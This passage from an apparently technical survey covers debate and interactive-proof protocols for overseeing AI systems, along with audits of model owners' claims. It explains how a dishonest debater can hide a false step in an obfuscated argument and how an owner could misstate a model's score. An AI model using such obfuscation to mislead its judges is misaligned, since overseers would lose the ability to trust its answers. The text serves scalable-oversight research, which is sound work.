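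If Alice's total is false, at least one of her numbers for the two halves must also be false, because two true numbers would add up to the true total. Bob can therefore name a half with a false number in every round, until Alice has called a single forged invoice genuine and the judge opens it. If Alice's original total is true, she can give true numbers in every round, and the last invoice will be as she described it whichever halves Bob names.

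The judge has done 20 additions, read fewer than 500 bits and opened one invoice. For a billion invoices, she would need 30 rounds but would still open only one. She uses no randomness and cannot err if the honest debater plays correctly.

Once the judge knows the exact count, she also knows whether it is odd. With a single prover, she needed at least 900,000 openings to settle that claim with a 5% chance of error, however long she and the prover talked. In the debate, Bob chooses the path through the blocks. In the single-prover protocol by Amir and colleagues, the judge picks each block at random, so she may have only one chance in a million of reaching the false invoice if the count is wrong by one.

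In step 2, an honest Bob needs to know which half is false, not just that the total is wrong. If the only error is in one invoice and he doesn't know where, he must guess in every round, and his chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million. After a wrong guess, Alice can tell the truth for the rest of the debate and win. So to be sure of winning, an honest Bob has to open practically the whole archive, unless he has another way to find the error. An honest Alice has to know the count for any half he might name. Debaters with limited computing time may not be able to do this much work when the dispute is about a long argument instead of an archive.

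The judge must also be able to open the last invoice. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Halving a computation

The method also works for disputes about what a computer program does. Suppose Alice claims that a program's memory will go from state a to state b in 2ᵏ steps. She states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the run she has wrong. After k rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge carries it out herself.

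Write Rₖ(a, b) for the claim that the program gets from a to b in 2ᵏ steps. Then

Rₖ(a, b) is true exactly when there is a state m such that Rₖ₋₁(a, m) and Rₖ₋₁(m, b) are both true.

"Both" means "for every choice of half", so repeating this k times produces a quantified formula of the form "there is an m₁ such that for every choice of half there is an m₂ such that...", ending in a claim about one step. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices. This leads to the theorem Irving and colleagues state, that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debaters produce the right answer.

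1. A program with s bits of memory, counting its place in the program, has at most 2ˢ possible states. If it ever returned to an earlier state it would loop forever, so a program that finishes does so within 2ˢ steps. A debate about its result needs only about s rounds.
2. Now work backwards from the end of the debate. After the last move, the judge's check of one step decides who wins. Before a move by Bob, Alice can force a win exactly when she can do so after each of his possible moves. Before a move by Alice, she can force a win exactly when at least one of her moves leaves her able to do so.
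3. "Each" and "at least one" are also what "for every" and "there is" mean in the formula. By the time the argument gets back to the first move, it has shown that Alice can force a win exactly when the whole formula is true.

Debates of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out the winner by trying the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory for each. A program with 1,000 bits of memory could run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer could ever finish. The debate about its result would take 1,000 rounds, and the judge would read about a million bits.

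Irving and colleagues compared ways of training AI by the class of problems that a human could supervise, using the link between debates and PSPACE that goes back to the 1981 work on alternation. A human who can only supply answers can supervise problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A human who checks answers that the system finds can supervise problems in NP, and one who judges debates can supervise problems in PSPACE. They call these comparisons "analogies only" because they don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

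The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. People tend to accept a bad argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could win by saying what the judge wants to hear. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, or finding people who judge well and giving their verdicts more weight.

This worry disappears when the last step is an operation in a computer program. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) uses halving to let a client with a weak computer get a correct result from several servers, as long as at least one is honest. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a protocol from this line of work is in commercial use. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to training neural networks. If two companies say they ran the same training program but report different results, a referee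 finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation in that step on which they disagree. She carries out only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues first had to make sure honest companies would agree. Different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so rounding gives slightly different results. Two honest companies could therefore disagree, and the referee would accuse one of them of lying. Arun and colleagues solved this with a software library that fixes the order of the additions. Irving and colleagues likewise say halving settles disputes about a program only if it gives the same result on every run.

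### When the judge's rule is a human opinion

By Shamir's theorem, a judge can verify any problem in PSPACE with only one prover, so a second debater does not enlarge the class of problems the judge can verify. But the one-prover protocol requires the judge's rule to be written as a formula, which nobody can do for human judgement. Theorists therefore often treat human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers yes-or-no questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Li and colleagues still use this model in their 2026 paper.

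At the end of that protocol, the judge needs a polynomial's value at a point that matches no actual case, so the oracle can't supply it. In principle, she could define a polynomial that agrees with a lawyer's opinions on all actual contracts and compute the value from those opinions, but with 100 optional clauses she would have to ask about 2¹⁰⁰ contracts. She can't rely on the prover for the value either, since he may lie.

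Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, gives evidence that the missing values cause the trouble. If the oracle also answers questions about the values of its own polynomial, one prover is again enough for PSPACE with that oracle.

A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. The debate theorem relativises because its proof only needs the judge to check the last step, and that step can be a question to the oracle. The one technical condition is that the program's questions to the oracle must count toward its memory limit, because otherwise it could ask questions too long for the judge to read. Russell and Sundaram (1993) build this condition into their version of the result in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*.

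### No other one-prover protocol can work

A cleverer protocol might conceivably manage without polynomials. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that none can cover all of PSPACE when the oracle's answers are random. Their proof uses the odd-count claim:

1. Let coin tosses decide the oracle's answer to each of the 2ⁿ questions of n bits. The claim is that the number of "yes" answers is odd. A program with little memory can decide it by asking every question in turn and remembering whether the count so far is odd.
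2. A judge with polynomial running time can ask only a tiny fraction of the questions. If n is 100 and she asks a million, she asks the average question with probability less than one in 10²⁴.
3. Take an oracle for which the claim is true, and change its answer to a question that she is very unlikely to ask. The claim is now false, but the prover can argue as if nothing had changed. She accepts with almost the same probability as before, so she is wrong about one of the two oracles.
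4. Pairing up the oracles like this shows that, once n is large enough, any given judge is wrong for at least a third of them. Repeating the argument for larger and larger n gives her zero probability of being right for every n.

Two debaters settle the same claim in n rounds, and the judge asks the oracle one question. Chang and colleagues extend their result to several cooperating provers, so the debaters' advantage comes from competing rather than from their number. The theorem still allows one-prover proofs of some claims that involve an oracle, and Chen and colleagues have built such proofs.

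An oracle can also increase how much of a debate the judge must read. Condon and colleagues had shown that a constant number of bits is enough for PSPACE, but Russell and Sundaram proved that this fails with a random oracle, even if the limit is raised from a constant to any fixed power of n. Suppose Bob says that one of the archive's million invoices is forged. He needs 20 bits to tell the judge which one, but she reads only ten bits of the debate before she opens one invoice. For any given coin tosses, those ten bits can lead her to at most 1,024 different invoices. So for some invoice, the debaters have at most about a one in a thousand chance of getting her to open it, and if that invoice is the forged one, Bob can hardly ever prove it.

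### The rule that results should relativise

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have drawn from these results the rule of thumb that a theorem about interactive proofs is useful for AI safety only if it relativises. They list what a polynomial-time judge needs to decide three classes of problems, first when she has the deciding rule in writing and then when part of it is an oracle.

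| Class | With a written rule | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE: solvable with a polynomial amount of memory | One untrusted prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP: every "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long | Two provers who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing debaters who can question separate copies of each other |
| RE: a computer can eventually confirm every "yes", with no time limit | Two provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters who can point to places in tables of unlimited size |

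For NEXP, suppose Alice claims that three colours are enough for a map so large that nobody could write down the colouring. Bob asks one copy of her for the colour of one country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what he asked the other, so Alice can't adjust her answers to fit together and has to answer from one fixed colouring. If that colouring is faulty, Bob can show the judge a border with the same colour on both sides. The institute's researchers don't take the last row seriously as a proposal, since no real computer has unlimited memory.

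*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* matches a wider range of training proposals to complexity classes. It assumes that humans can reliably solve any problem in P and that models can be arbitrarily capable. The institute's rule adds a test that such a proposal should still pass when human judgement is treated as an oracle.

The researchers call their rule a heuristic, partly because they have no exact definition of a result that fails to relativise. They would welcome an application that violated the rule, since techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful. They also consider relativising necessary but not sufficient. An oracle that everyone can consult represents the limits of human intuition, but an AI system may have intuitions that it can't explain in steps a human could judge. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving represent these intuitions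 with a second oracle, which only the debaters can consult.

Human judgement isn't random, either, since similar contracts usually get similar verdicts. The theorem by Chang and colleagues covers almost all oracles, so human judgement could be an exception. Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from results about random oracles, and Shamir's theorem shows why, because it is true without an oracle and false with almost any. So the case for the heuristic has to rest on a judge being able to ask people questions but not write down how they decide. To get around Chang and colleagues' theorem, a one-prover protocol would need some regularity in human judgement precise enough to use in a proof.

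The heuristic doesn't apply when a program can check the answers. Amit and colleagues train "self-proving" models, which must convince a fixed checking program that each answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that researchers write this program by hand, and that it must reject wrong answers from any possible prover. Because the program's rule is written down, one prover is enough, and the model can use techniques that fail with an oracle.

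A written rule also exists when a language model with known weights replaces the human judge, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues. A single prover could then show what verdict the model would give, but not whether a human would agree. Two competing parties may still need less computing. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof from a single prover takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running the program, while their method with two companies and a referee takes less than ten times as much.

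## 2020 to 2025: debaters who cannot find every flaw

Halving settles a dispute only if the honest debater can tell, in every round, which half contains the lie. In a dispute about an archive, he can open invoices beforehand until he knows, but he may have no way to find out when the dispute is about an argument in ordinary language.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, circular train tracks and a ball on a string. Judges had to answer all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would be hard for them. Some dishonest debaters evaded questions or changed the meaning of a word mid-debate, and Barnes and Christiano found rules to prevent this. But they found no remedy for the *obfuscated argument*, which contains a fatal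 error that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step to attack.

### Hiding one false step among a million

Barnes and Christiano show how to construct such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so at least one must be false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F"; otherwise it is "A". Bob knows that one of them is wrong, but unless he can find out whether A is true, he has to guess which.

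Alice then defends whichever claim he challenges, S. She picks another toss-up, B, and makes two new claims: "if B, then S" and "if the first claim is true, then S". If S is true, both are true. If S is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. When S is false, exactly one of the final claims is false, however often she repeats this.

After 20 splits, there are 1,048,576 possible final claims. Alice doesn't have to write them all out, because the debate follows a single path and she makes only two claims per round. She also doesn't need to know where the false claim is. Bob's chance of reaching it in one debate is one in 1,048,576, so he would need about 3.1 million debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. The judge would have the same chance if she checked 996,148 of the final claims herself.

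An honest Alice may also need a long argument in which every step has to be right. A dishonest Bob can then say there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it, just as an honest Bob would. If the judge checks one final claim, she will find it true, but she almost certainly would have even if Alice had been lying. If she rules for Alice, liars can win with obfuscated arguments, and if she rules for Bob, anyone can defeat a long honest argument without finding a mistake in it.

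A simpler example uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A fast test shows it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows she is wrong, but if he could always tell which half of her argument was false, he could find a factor by repeated halving. No published method can factor numbers this large in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of the fast test would be much easier to find than a factor. They found no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments. They mapped less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any single final claim was between probabilities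 of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of her own opinion to side with the honest debater.

One difficulty is that experts often know things from experience. A physicist may be justifiably 90% confident of an answer but unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing time, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. For polynomial-time debaters, that means the class MA, rather than all of PSPACE as in the 2018 theorem. In MA, every "yes" answer has a fairly short written proof that a judge who can flip coins can check quickly.

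### Agreeing on the steps in advance

Obfuscation works because Alice chooses how to break up her argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024), everyone agrees on the steps beforehand. The steps form a program, which can be written in ordinary language, and some may require human judgement. Alice claims the program's answer is "yes", and Bob disputes it.

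The simplest version is the halving method from 2018, with the honest debater's work now counted too. Suppose the program takes T steps and uses S bits of memory. In each round, Bob runs the disputed part of the program up to its midpoint. If the memory at that point differs from what Alice claimed, he disputes the first half. Otherwise, he disputes the second. If the last remaining step requires human judgement, the judge asks a person.

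If T is 1,048,576, Bob runs 524,288 steps in the first round and half as many in each later round, so he runs fewer than T steps in total. An honest Alice runs the program once and keeps a record. The judge reads 20 descriptions of the memory and asks at most one question.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater needs time of order T log T, where the logarithm comes from tracking the program's position. The judge needs time of order S log T and a constant number of human judgements. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because computing power cannot change what the agreed program does. If the debaters can also cross-examine separate copies of each other, the judge's time no longer depends on S.

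Alice may also propose the plan herself, with a written justification of each part, as long as a person could check it by reading all of it. The theorem's time limit covers only the work of defending the plan, and finding a good plan may take much longer.

### When people disagree about a step

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. In one of the examples in the 2023 paper, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions tell Alice to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is partly a matter of opinion, so the protocol changes:

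1. At each such step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", for example 3/4.
2. She and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 3/4, the program continues as if the answer were "yes". This happens with probability 3/4 as long as one of them picks honestly.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step. The judge then puts that question to many people, and Bob wins if the share who say "yes" is too far from 3/4.

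A dishonest Alice could misstate each probability by too little for the judge to notice, and the small errors could add up. Suppose a program outputs "yes" only if a million human judgements all come out "yes". If people always answer "yes", the program always outputs "yes". If each judgement instead has a one in a million chance of being "no", the program outputs "yes" only 37% of the time. To tell these cases apart at a single step, the judge would have to detect a difference of one in a million.

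The theorem therefore requires the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, which means that changing the probabilities of all the human judgements by at most δ changes the probability that the program outputs "yes" by less than K × δ. For the program that needs a million "yes" answers, K is more than 600,000. For a program that picks one invoice at random and gets a human judgement of whether it looks genuine, K is about 1. The judge needs on the order of K² judgements, because the number of samples again grows with the square of the precision. The honest debater needs time of order K² × T log T and wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise.

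If K doesn't grow with T, the number of judgements is constant, but the constant in the published proof is enormous. For K = 1, the judge collects

192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million

judgements on the disputed step. A judge who trusts nobody could run the whole program with at most T judgements, so with these constants the debate saves nothing unless the program has more than 20 million steps. A more careful proof could probably reduce the constant. But whatever it is, debate needs fewer judgements for long programs only if K grows more slowly than √T.

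### The price of a complete argument

In all these versions, the honest debater must be able to carry out the entire computation in steps that a person could check. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving explain why this may be too much work. A language model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, and a justification that people can follow might need about as many steps as there are words in the data.

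It would help if Alice could give a short argument in her own terms and explain only the step that Bob disputes. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, a full explanation has a million steps. Instead of all million, Alice would write the 1,000 steps of her argument and 1,000 more for the disputed one. But she could then choose steps that neither debater can evaluate, which would make obfuscation possible again.

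Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the RSA example, he could secretly multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice to factor the result. Since he knows the factors, he can prove it if she answers wrongly. But for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data and are hard to reverse, creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. They could not say in general when the test would work.

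### An opponent who only estimates

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover*, and Bob is the *estimator*, whose only task is to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate uses a *decomposition*, a set of sub-claims with a rule that computes the truth of the main claim from the truth of the sub-claims.

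1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward if a random draw with his probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on the answers to the ones before it. A computer draws answers with these probabilities and applies the rule. If the result differs from his probability for the current claim in the direction Alice predicted, she gains. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
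4. Alice picks the sub-claim on which the debate continues. After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last sub-claim directly, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's probability was and whether she predicted the direction.

The game is zero-sum. Alice now chooses where the debate goes next, as Bob did in earlier protocols, so Bob can win even if he can't locate an error, provided Alice can't find a probability of his that is wrong.

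He can use this to defeat her argument, which has a million final claims. He knows that F is false, so he gives it a probability of 0%. When Alice splits it into "A" and "if A, then F", he gives "A" 50%. He gives "if A, then F" 0% if "A" is true and 100% if "A" is false. These estimates rule out both claims being true, so they agree with his 0% for F. He divides his doubt in the same way at every later split and ends up giving each final claim a probability of 99.9999%. Alice can gain a millionth of a point by saying that this is too low, but about one time in a million the claim is false and she loses almost a full point, so on average she gains nothing.

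The general proof constructs a suitable Bob for any given Alice. Bob starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a small computation that can consult Alice distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers, on average over the questions, the proof adjusts the probabilities to remove the difference. Bringing every such computation's advantage below δ takes on the order of 2^q/δ² adjustments. Alice's choices are themselves computations of this kind, so she can then gain little from Bob's remaining errors.

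### Why an honest Alice needs a stable argument

Suppose 66 of 99 papers support some finding, so the claim that most of them do is true. A dishonest Bob gives the claim a probability of only 60%. To be consistent, his probabilities for the individual papers have to imply a 40% chance that most papers don't support the finding. The least conspicuous way to do this is to assume a 40% chance that 17 of the 66 papers, picked at random, don't support it. His probability for each of the 66 is then 10.3 percentage points too low, and Alice can expose him by picking any one of them.

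If only 50 papers support the finding, a single failure removes the majority. Bob can understate each paper by just 0.8 points and still tell the same lie about the main claim.

A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if errors of at most e in Bob's overall probabilities for the sub-claims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × e. For the list with 66 supporting papers, ρ is just under 4, and for the list with 50 it is 50 (here ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity). The original 2025 theorem defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in July 2026. The original condition limited the error in each sub-claim's probability given the answers before it, which prevents papers from failing together as they do in this example. The corrected condition limits only the error in each sub-claim's overall probability.

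The payments grow by a factor of ρ from each stage to the next, so that exposing Bob late in the debate more than makes up for anything Alice lost earlier. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, the largest possible payments are 1/16 for the opening answer, 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the human judgement. If Alice is honest and 66 papers support the finding, she earns these amounts on average:

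| What Bob does | Opening answer | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 60%, then keeps his estimates consistent | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.103 | 0.1405 |
| Says 60%, then tells the truth about the papers | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |

Bob, the estimator, loses least by telling the truth. If Alice lies about the main claim, a good estimator keeps her average reward close to zero, so she also does better by being honest.

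A debater's reward for honesty shrinks as the debate gets deeper. With d rounds of splitting, she can count on only 1/ρ^(d+1), and a system in training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before that reward becomes detectable. For five rounds with 99 sub-claims each, the full tree has about 9.5 billion final claims. In that case, ρ^d is about 1,000 if two thirds of the sub-claims support the main claim each time, and more than 300 million if only a bare majority does.

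### Arguments in which every step matters

If a claim is true only when all its q sub-claims are true, ρ equals q, and debate takes no less work than going through the whole tree. Most mathematical proofs have this form. An unstable argument doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because the guarantee against liars doesn't depend on stability. But an honest Alice with only an unstable argument can't earn a useful reward.

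Barnes raised this objection in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary that Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote for other researchers. She pointed out that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. The original problem was to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could always have avoided being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As an example of knowledge without a stable argument to support it, she described a model that has learned to translate without ever seeing translated texts, and she credited the example to Christiano. Irving agreed that the result should not much change anyone's view of how serious a problem obfuscation is.

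The protocol's value depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice can make an unstable argument stable by supporting each step with enough independent evidence and taking a majority vote. They suggest that scientific claims based on noisy data may often allow this, and that a computer could check the mathematical parts separately. But the protocol doesn't test whether the evidence is independent. If ten papers rely on the same faulty data, they can all be wrong together, and the vote will give the judge false confidence. Independence therefore matters for safety as well as usefulness when Alice relies on such votes.

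### What kind of honesty the theorem promises

The guarantee holds on average over a collection of questions, so the judge may still be misled about a particular question. It also applies to a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then chooses his best reply. Suppose Alice can give a stable argument on all but 1% of the questions, and can answer every sub-claim correctly on all but 1%. If she then plays almost as well as possible against a Bob who replies almost as well as possible, she answers fewer than 5% of the original questions wrongly.

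The proof builds Bob's strategy from Alice's, so his has to be a response to hers. The proof also uses the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. It shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but doesn't give a practical way to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that ordinary training will find him, and recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Bob also needs access to the same knowledge as Alice. In reply to another reader of the summary, Irving warned that a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

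For questions of n bits, Bob is a circuit whose size is at most a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where each gate may consult Alice and η is the extra reward that a lying Alice might still collect. This η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or she would gain too much by lying. Even for five rounds of three-way majority votes with ρ = 3/2, and at most 5% wrong answers, the formula gives about 50 billion gates for each bit of the question, before the constant. The tree in that debate has only 243 final claims. The theorem is useful only for much larger problems, in which each claim still has few sub-claims.

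| Protocol | Human judgements | What the judge reads | Honest debater's work | Claims left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed program, fixed judgements | At most one | About S log T bits | About T log T | Those whose full argument is too long for the honest debater to work through |
| Agreed program, varying judgements | About K² | About log T bits for each bit of the question put to people | About K² × T log T | Also those for which small shifts in judgement add up |
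| Prover-estimator | One per debate, over about ρ^d debates in training | q sub-claims and their probabilities in each of d rounds | Alice answers the sub-claims on one path; Bob's work is exponential in q | Those with only fragile arguments, or with sub-claims Alice can't answer |

### Open problems

The 2023 theorems assume that debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that human judgement is the right standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work if the predictions were only roughly right, or if people answered a limited number of questions wrongly.

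*Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes several questions about the estimator's work. The institute's researchers want to know which factors in the size of Bob's circuit are necessary, and whether some protocol could make honesty the best strategy without giving Bob so much more computing power than Alice. The factor that is exponential in q comes from representing every possible combination of answers to the sub-claims, and they suggest that a better definition of stability might avoid it. They suspect that finding Bob's strategy takes exponential time in general, but have not proved it.

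They also expect most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For example, before Alice lists evidence, she may have to say what the question means, and if she gets that wrong, more evidence won't help. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. As a possible solution, the researchers suggest that accidental mistakes usually do less damage than deliberate ones, so a protocol that only had to prevent deliberate mistakes might need less stability.

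In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that they believed a guarantee could hold only on average. Li and colleagues disproved this in October 2026 with a protocol that covers the same stable arguments and works for every individual question.

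## 2021 to 2026: checking claims about data and models

The claim that an AI model answers 70% of questions correctly also covers a very large number of facts. To learn one of these facts, someone has to collect a question, run the model and check its answer, which may take an expert or a laboratory experiment. The model's owner can usually do more of this work than anyone else, but also has an interest in the result.

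Collecting a case may take much less work than evaluating it. A company can record thousands of conversations with its chatbot automatically, while a doctor might need ten minutes to judge one piece of medical advice. Researchers therefore count the cases a judge collects separately from the *labels* she obtains for herself. A label is the right answer to a case, or the score that a model's answer deserves.

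### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, describes a seller who says he has collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it. If the buyer tests the model and finds that it is right 80% of the time, she still doesn't know whether better training would have produced a similar model that is right 90% of the time. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, called this problem *PAC verification*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The judge should accept a model whose error rate is close to the lowest in its class, and reject one that is worse by more than some tolerance η. A class might consist of all diagnostic rules that use only three symptoms.

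*Refereed Learning* describes a simple version of their protocol, for a judge who wants to know which of two models makes fewer errors:

1. The judge collects on the order of 1/η² cases without labels, and on the order of 1/η cases with labels. She mixes them together and sends them all to the prover without the labels.
2. The prover labels every case.
3. She compares his labels with the ones she already has, and rejects if any differ. Otherwise, she uses his labels to compare the models.

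For η = 0.02, this means on the order of 2,500 unlabelled cases and 50 labelled ones. If the prover gives false labels to at least 2% of the cases, 50 hidden labels expose him 64% of the time, and exposing him 95% of the time again takes 149. If he gives fewer, he changes each model's measured error rate by less than two percentage points.

The judge still has to collect as many cases as she would without help. Goldwasser and colleagues looked for protocols in which she needs much less data than it takes to train a good model. One of their protocols covers rules that combine a small number of odd-count checks (Fourier-sparse functions). The prover can ask for the label of any case, while the judge sees only random labelled cases. She asks him a set of questions, some of which she already knows the answers to. But Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class of functions for which checking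 a model takes as much data as learning one, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Auditing a model with its owner's help

A regulator or customer may only want to know whether a model's advertised score is right. In the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, the judge is an auditor and the prover is the model's owner. The honest prover in the count-of-ones protocols for an archive usually knew the exact count, but an honest owner doesn't know the exact score because he can't test the model on every possible question. The auditor therefore has to tolerate a small error in the owner's claim.

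Suppose the claimed score is 70%. The auditor wants to accept the claim if the true score is within one percentage point of that, and reject it if the true score is more than three points away. The gap between these limits, g, is 0.02.

1. The auditor picks a random sample of questions.
2. The owner evaluates the model's answer to each one and reports the scores.
3. The auditor checks that the average is close to 70%. She then evaluates a few randomly chosen answers herself, and rejects if any of his scores is wrong.

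The owner makes on the order of 1/g² evaluations, or 2,500, and the auditor on the order of 1/g, or 50. Constant factors make both numbers larger in practice. With 87,641 questions, the model's score on the sample is within half a point of its true score at least 97.5% of the time. The auditor can then accept a reported average within 1.5 points of 70%. If the true score is more than three points from 70%, a dishonest owner has to misstate the sample's average by more than one point to be accepted. More than 1% of his reported scores must then be false, and 368 random checks find one of them with probability 97.5%.

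Without the owner's help, she would need 18,445 evaluations for the same 5% chance of error. His help cuts her work by 98%, but he does almost five times as much work as she would have done alone.

Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of evaluations can be reduced only by a constant factor. An owner can answer as though his model were a few points better than it is, and the auditor notices only if she evaluates one of the few answers whose real score differs. She therefore needs on the order of 1/g evaluations. As in Amir and colleagues' protocols, the owner and auditor together need on the order of 1/g² evaluations, as many as an auditor working alone.

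In their count protocol, the honest prover made a new estimate for each block, so his work grew as 1/g³. Here the owner evaluates one sample and all later messages refer to it. If he sends only the sample's total and then defends it block by block, the auditor also reads far fewer bits, on the order of 1/g up to logarithmic factors.

An honest owner will sometimes fail such an audit by chance. Couteau and colleagues show that an audit honest owners always pass would require the owner and auditor together to inspect a constant fraction of all possible cases. The company in Arnon and colleagues' Twitter example could therefore rule out a false accusation only by doing much more counting.

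### Who collects the questions

If the claim is about real use, the auditor has to collect all the questions herself, even though she evaluates only a few, because the owner could choose easy ones. Couteau and colleagues prove that she needs on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, no matter how many messages she exchanges with the owner or how many answers she evaluates.

To see why, suppose the model scores 66% in real use. The owner can act exactly as he would if it scored 70%, inventing whatever cases he needs. The auditor can catch him only by using her own cases, each of which gives her information of order g² about which score is right. Like Herman and Rothblum's impossibility results, this bound applies to a judge who can only observe random cases. It doesn't apply when the claimed score is close to 0% or 100%. For example, to check a claim that the model never gives a harmful answer, the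 auditor needs only on the order of 1/g cases, as with the claim that all the invoices are genuine.

The auditor doesn't have to collect so many cases if a program generates them. The program turns a random string into a test question, and a short seed determines the strings for the whole sample. The auditor sends the seed to the owner, who generates and evaluates all the questions. She can inspect any question by running the program on its string, so she generates only the ones she checks. The owner can't favour easy questions because he doesn't choose the strings.

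Several auditors can also share one sample. The owner first commits to a model, a question generator and a set of scoring rules. A public lottery draw then determines the strings. For one claim with g = 0.02, he needs 87,641 questions, as before. For 100 claims about the same model, he needs only 179,744, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. Any number of auditors can then check his results, as long as he can't predict which questions each will pick.

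The claims can be about accuracy, harmful answers or fairness. For example, to compare a model's error rates for two groups of people, an auditor has to verify four proportions. Each certificate covers only the version of the model that the owner fixed before the draw, so an update requires a new audit.

A certificate based on generated questions is also evidence about real use only if the generator is realistic, which the protocol doesn't test. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between real and generated cases. The model's overall score in real use can then differ from its audit score by at most one point. For a group that makes up 5% of the generated cases, however, Couteau and colleagues' bound allows a difference of 50 points. An audit with generated data can therefore be nearly useless for small groups even when its overall result is accurate.

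### When the two sides score answers differently

So far, a single wrong score has been enough to prove that the owner lied. If people score the answers, honest scorers will sometimes disagree, so the auditor has to allow for that.

Suppose the owner's scorers and the auditor's disagree about the correctness of 0.5% of answers. If his claim is true, her random checks find disagreements about 0.5% of the time. If it is off by more than her limit, g = 0.02, they find disagreements at least about 1.5% of the time. She can therefore count disagreements and reject the claim if the rate is above 1%.

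In general, let κ be the average difference between the two sides' scores. Couteau and colleagues' protocol works when g is greater than 2κ. The number of evaluations is on the order of 1/(g − 2κ)² for the owner and g/(g − 2κ)² for the auditor:

| Answers scored differently | Owner's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.9% | 250,000 | 5,000 |
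| More than 1% | Impossible | Impossible |

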